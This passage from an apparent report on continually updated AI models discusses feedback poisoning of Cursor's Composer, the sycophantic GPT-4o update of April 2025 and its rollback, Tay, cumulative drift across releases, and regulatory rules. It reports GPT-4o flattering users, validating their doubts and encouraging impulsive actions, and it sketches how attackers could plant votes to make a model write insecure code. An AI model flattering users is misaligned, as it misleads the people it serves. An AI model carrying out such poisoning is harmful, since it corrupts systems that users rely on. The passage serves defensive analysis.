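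Suppressing a useful suggestion takes a larger share of the feedback than promoting an unwanted one, but the effect may last longer. Honest users keep rejecting an unwanted suggestion whenever the model shows it, which counteracts the attack. Once the model has almost stopped showing a useful suggestion, few users can accept it. In adaptive-filter terms, the attack removes the excitation, the input that would have let the model correct itself.

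An attacker could ask Composer for code in their own project and keep only the edits that contain a particular security flaw. If Composer is rewarded when users keep its edits, each flawed edit would count as a success. As the previous section described, planted votes made a smaller model write insecure code fairly easily, but nobody has published such an attack on Composer. Honest sessions would far outnumber the attacker's, though few of them may involve the same security check.

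Two details of Cursor's service could increase the attacker's share ν. Cursor doesn't train on data from users who switch on its Privacy Mode, according to ConductAtlas, which records changes to companies' policies. If 1% of accounts are hostile and half of the honest users opt out, the hostile share of the training accounts rises to about 2%. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for individual organisations. In a company with 50 developers, one person would make up 2% of the users, although any damage would stay within that company.

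The short cycle also lets an attacker check, almost five times a day, the effect of one batch of reactions before sending the next. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching for bursts of feedback and sudden shifts in ratings, which would catch careless attackers but might miss patient ones.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Honest users can also push a model in a direction its operator doesn't want. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published on 29 April, attributes the problem to an excessive focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025),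 on 2 May.

OpenAI trains its chat models by reinforcement learning with a weighted mix of rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. In its early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

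A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point less than a frank one on the main reward, and three separate changes each shift the balance by 0.4 points towards flattery. Suppose also that the reference model gives the two answers equally often. With β = 0.1, the formula from the previous section gives these results:

| Changes included | Reward for flattery relative to frankness | Probability of the flattering answer |
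|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | 0.005% |
| One | −0.6 | 0.25% |
| Two | −0.2 | 12% |
| Three | +0.2 | 88% |

Testing any one change alone would have revealed almost nothing. (OpenAI has not published its actual weights, so the numbers are only an illustration.)

Before the release, the results of OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but most of their concern was about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the favourable results and released the update.

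The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by votes, and votes had just become part of the reward. If people approve of flattery, it raises both the reward in training and the score in the trial. Cursor's comparison has a similar weakness to the extent that it measures the reactions the loop rewards.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night, to reduce the harm, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

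OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as sycophancy, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to expert testers, offer some versions to volunteers first and announce even small updates. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but did not announce a cap on the influence of user votes.

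Limiting an attacker's share would not have prevented this failure, because the votes could have produced it with no attacker at all (ν = 0). A certificate that compares the model with one trained only on honest data would count this outcome as correct. The flattery counts as drift only against a different reference, such as OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave.

### What is known about Tay

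Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the usual example of users corrupting a model that learns. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 and took it offline within a day, after it had posted racist and other abusive messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, which it did not describe. Some of the offensive posts repeated what users had told Tay to say, which requires no learning. Microsoft never published enough detail to establish whether hostile messages retrained Tay's parameters, as people often assume. The episode is good evidence that users will attack a public chatbot within hours, but it doesn't show how fast an attack can change a model's parameters.

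### Small losses that add up

Jackson and colleagues say that the tests guard against a new version being worse than the previous one in unexpected ways. They don't say which version the tests use as a baseline. If it is always the last release, the tests don't limit how much worse the model can get over many releases.

At one release every five hours, there are 144 releases in 30 days. If each release lost 0.1% of the model's quality without anyone noticing, the model would retain 0.999^144, or about 87%, of its original quality after 30 days. After a year, it would have lost more than 80%. If each 0.1% change were instead randomly a gain or a loss, the net change after 144 releases would typically be only about 1.2%.

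A test would have to be enormous to catch such small steps. Suppose a model solves 70% of 1,000 test tasks. Chance alone makes the difference between two equally good versions vary by about 2 percentage points, so the operator might block a release that scores 4 points below the last one. A loss of 0.1% is only 0.07 points. Over 144 releases, this rule would raise about 3.3 false alarms if the model stayed the same, and about 3.5 alarms if it lost 0.1% every time. Detecting one such loss reliably would take more than 3 million tasks. (Running both versions on the same tasks reduces the noise, but rarely by enough.)

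Researchers who study medical software call this kind of decline "bio-creep". *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated rules for approving a series of updates. Bio-creep occurred regularly under rules that didn't control the overall rate of wrong approvals. Two rules that did control it limited the decline and still approved most useful updates. However, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that earlier guarantees of this kind hold only if the data distribution stays the same. The developer may also choose new updates in response to earlier test results, much as an attacker who watches the model does.

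### A fixed reference version

Comparing every release with one fixed version shows losses as they accumulate. In the example above, the expected gap reaches 4 points after about 60 releases, or 12 to 13 days. If the operator blocks any version more than 2% worse than the fixed version, the total loss can't exceed 2% plus the test's error, however many releases follow.

A fixed reference becomes less useful as the model improves. A model that has become 10% better since the reference was set can lose all of that gain, and a little more, before it fails the test. If the operator instead compared each version with the best earlier score, ordinary versions would often fail, because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. With 144 equally good versions and 1,000 tasks, the top score would typically be almost 4 points too high. Moving the reference occasionally is a workable compromise.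 With a tolerance of 2% and a new reference every three months, the loss could reach about 8% a year, apart from test error.

This limit applies only to what the tests measure. A coding test wouldn't have detected GPT-4o's flattery. If an attacker targets a subject that comes up in one request in 100,000, a test of 1,000 randomly chosen requests has a 1% chance of including it.

Tests can also lose their value. Cursor trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI, which had by then acquired Cursor, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports. The training data accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's code, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench. Cursor couldn't tell how large the advantage was, so it left that score out of the announcement and began revising the benchmark. To run the reference model on the new test, an operator in this position needs to have kept the model itself, not only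 its old scores.

### Returning to an earlier version

OpenAI could undo its update by restoring the previous model because that version predated the problem. If a model were updated every five hours and a problem went unnoticed for three days, about 14 newer versions would have been trained on top of the first bad one, so going back one version would achieve little. The operator would need to know when the problem started and restore a version from before then, losing whatever the model had since learned from honest users.

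User reactions collected during those days include the ones that caused the problem, so training on them again could bring it back. OpenAI didn't say in its two reports what happened to the votes that users cast on the sycophantic version. An attacker who can repeatedly make new versions fail their tests can stop the model from learning, as with the intrusion detector's false-alarm limit.

### What the rules require

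Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk AI systems. If such a system keeps learning after release, its developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs affect its later inputs. They must also take measures against data poisoning where appropriate. The article sets no numerical limit on drift.

These duties do not apply yet because an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reports. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to set out how developers can comply. A general coding assistant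 like Composer would not normally count as high-risk.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve future changes to a medical device in advance if the maker submits a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains that the maker can then make the approved changes without a new application for each. The FDA published final guidance in December 2024 and a newer final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the following August. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also covers when a change still needs a new submission.

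Such a plan works somewhat like projection, with limits the regulator has approved, but those limits usually have to describe the device's tested performance rather than its parameters. If the plan compares each update only with the previous one, small losses can still add up, so it needs a fixed version that every update must match.
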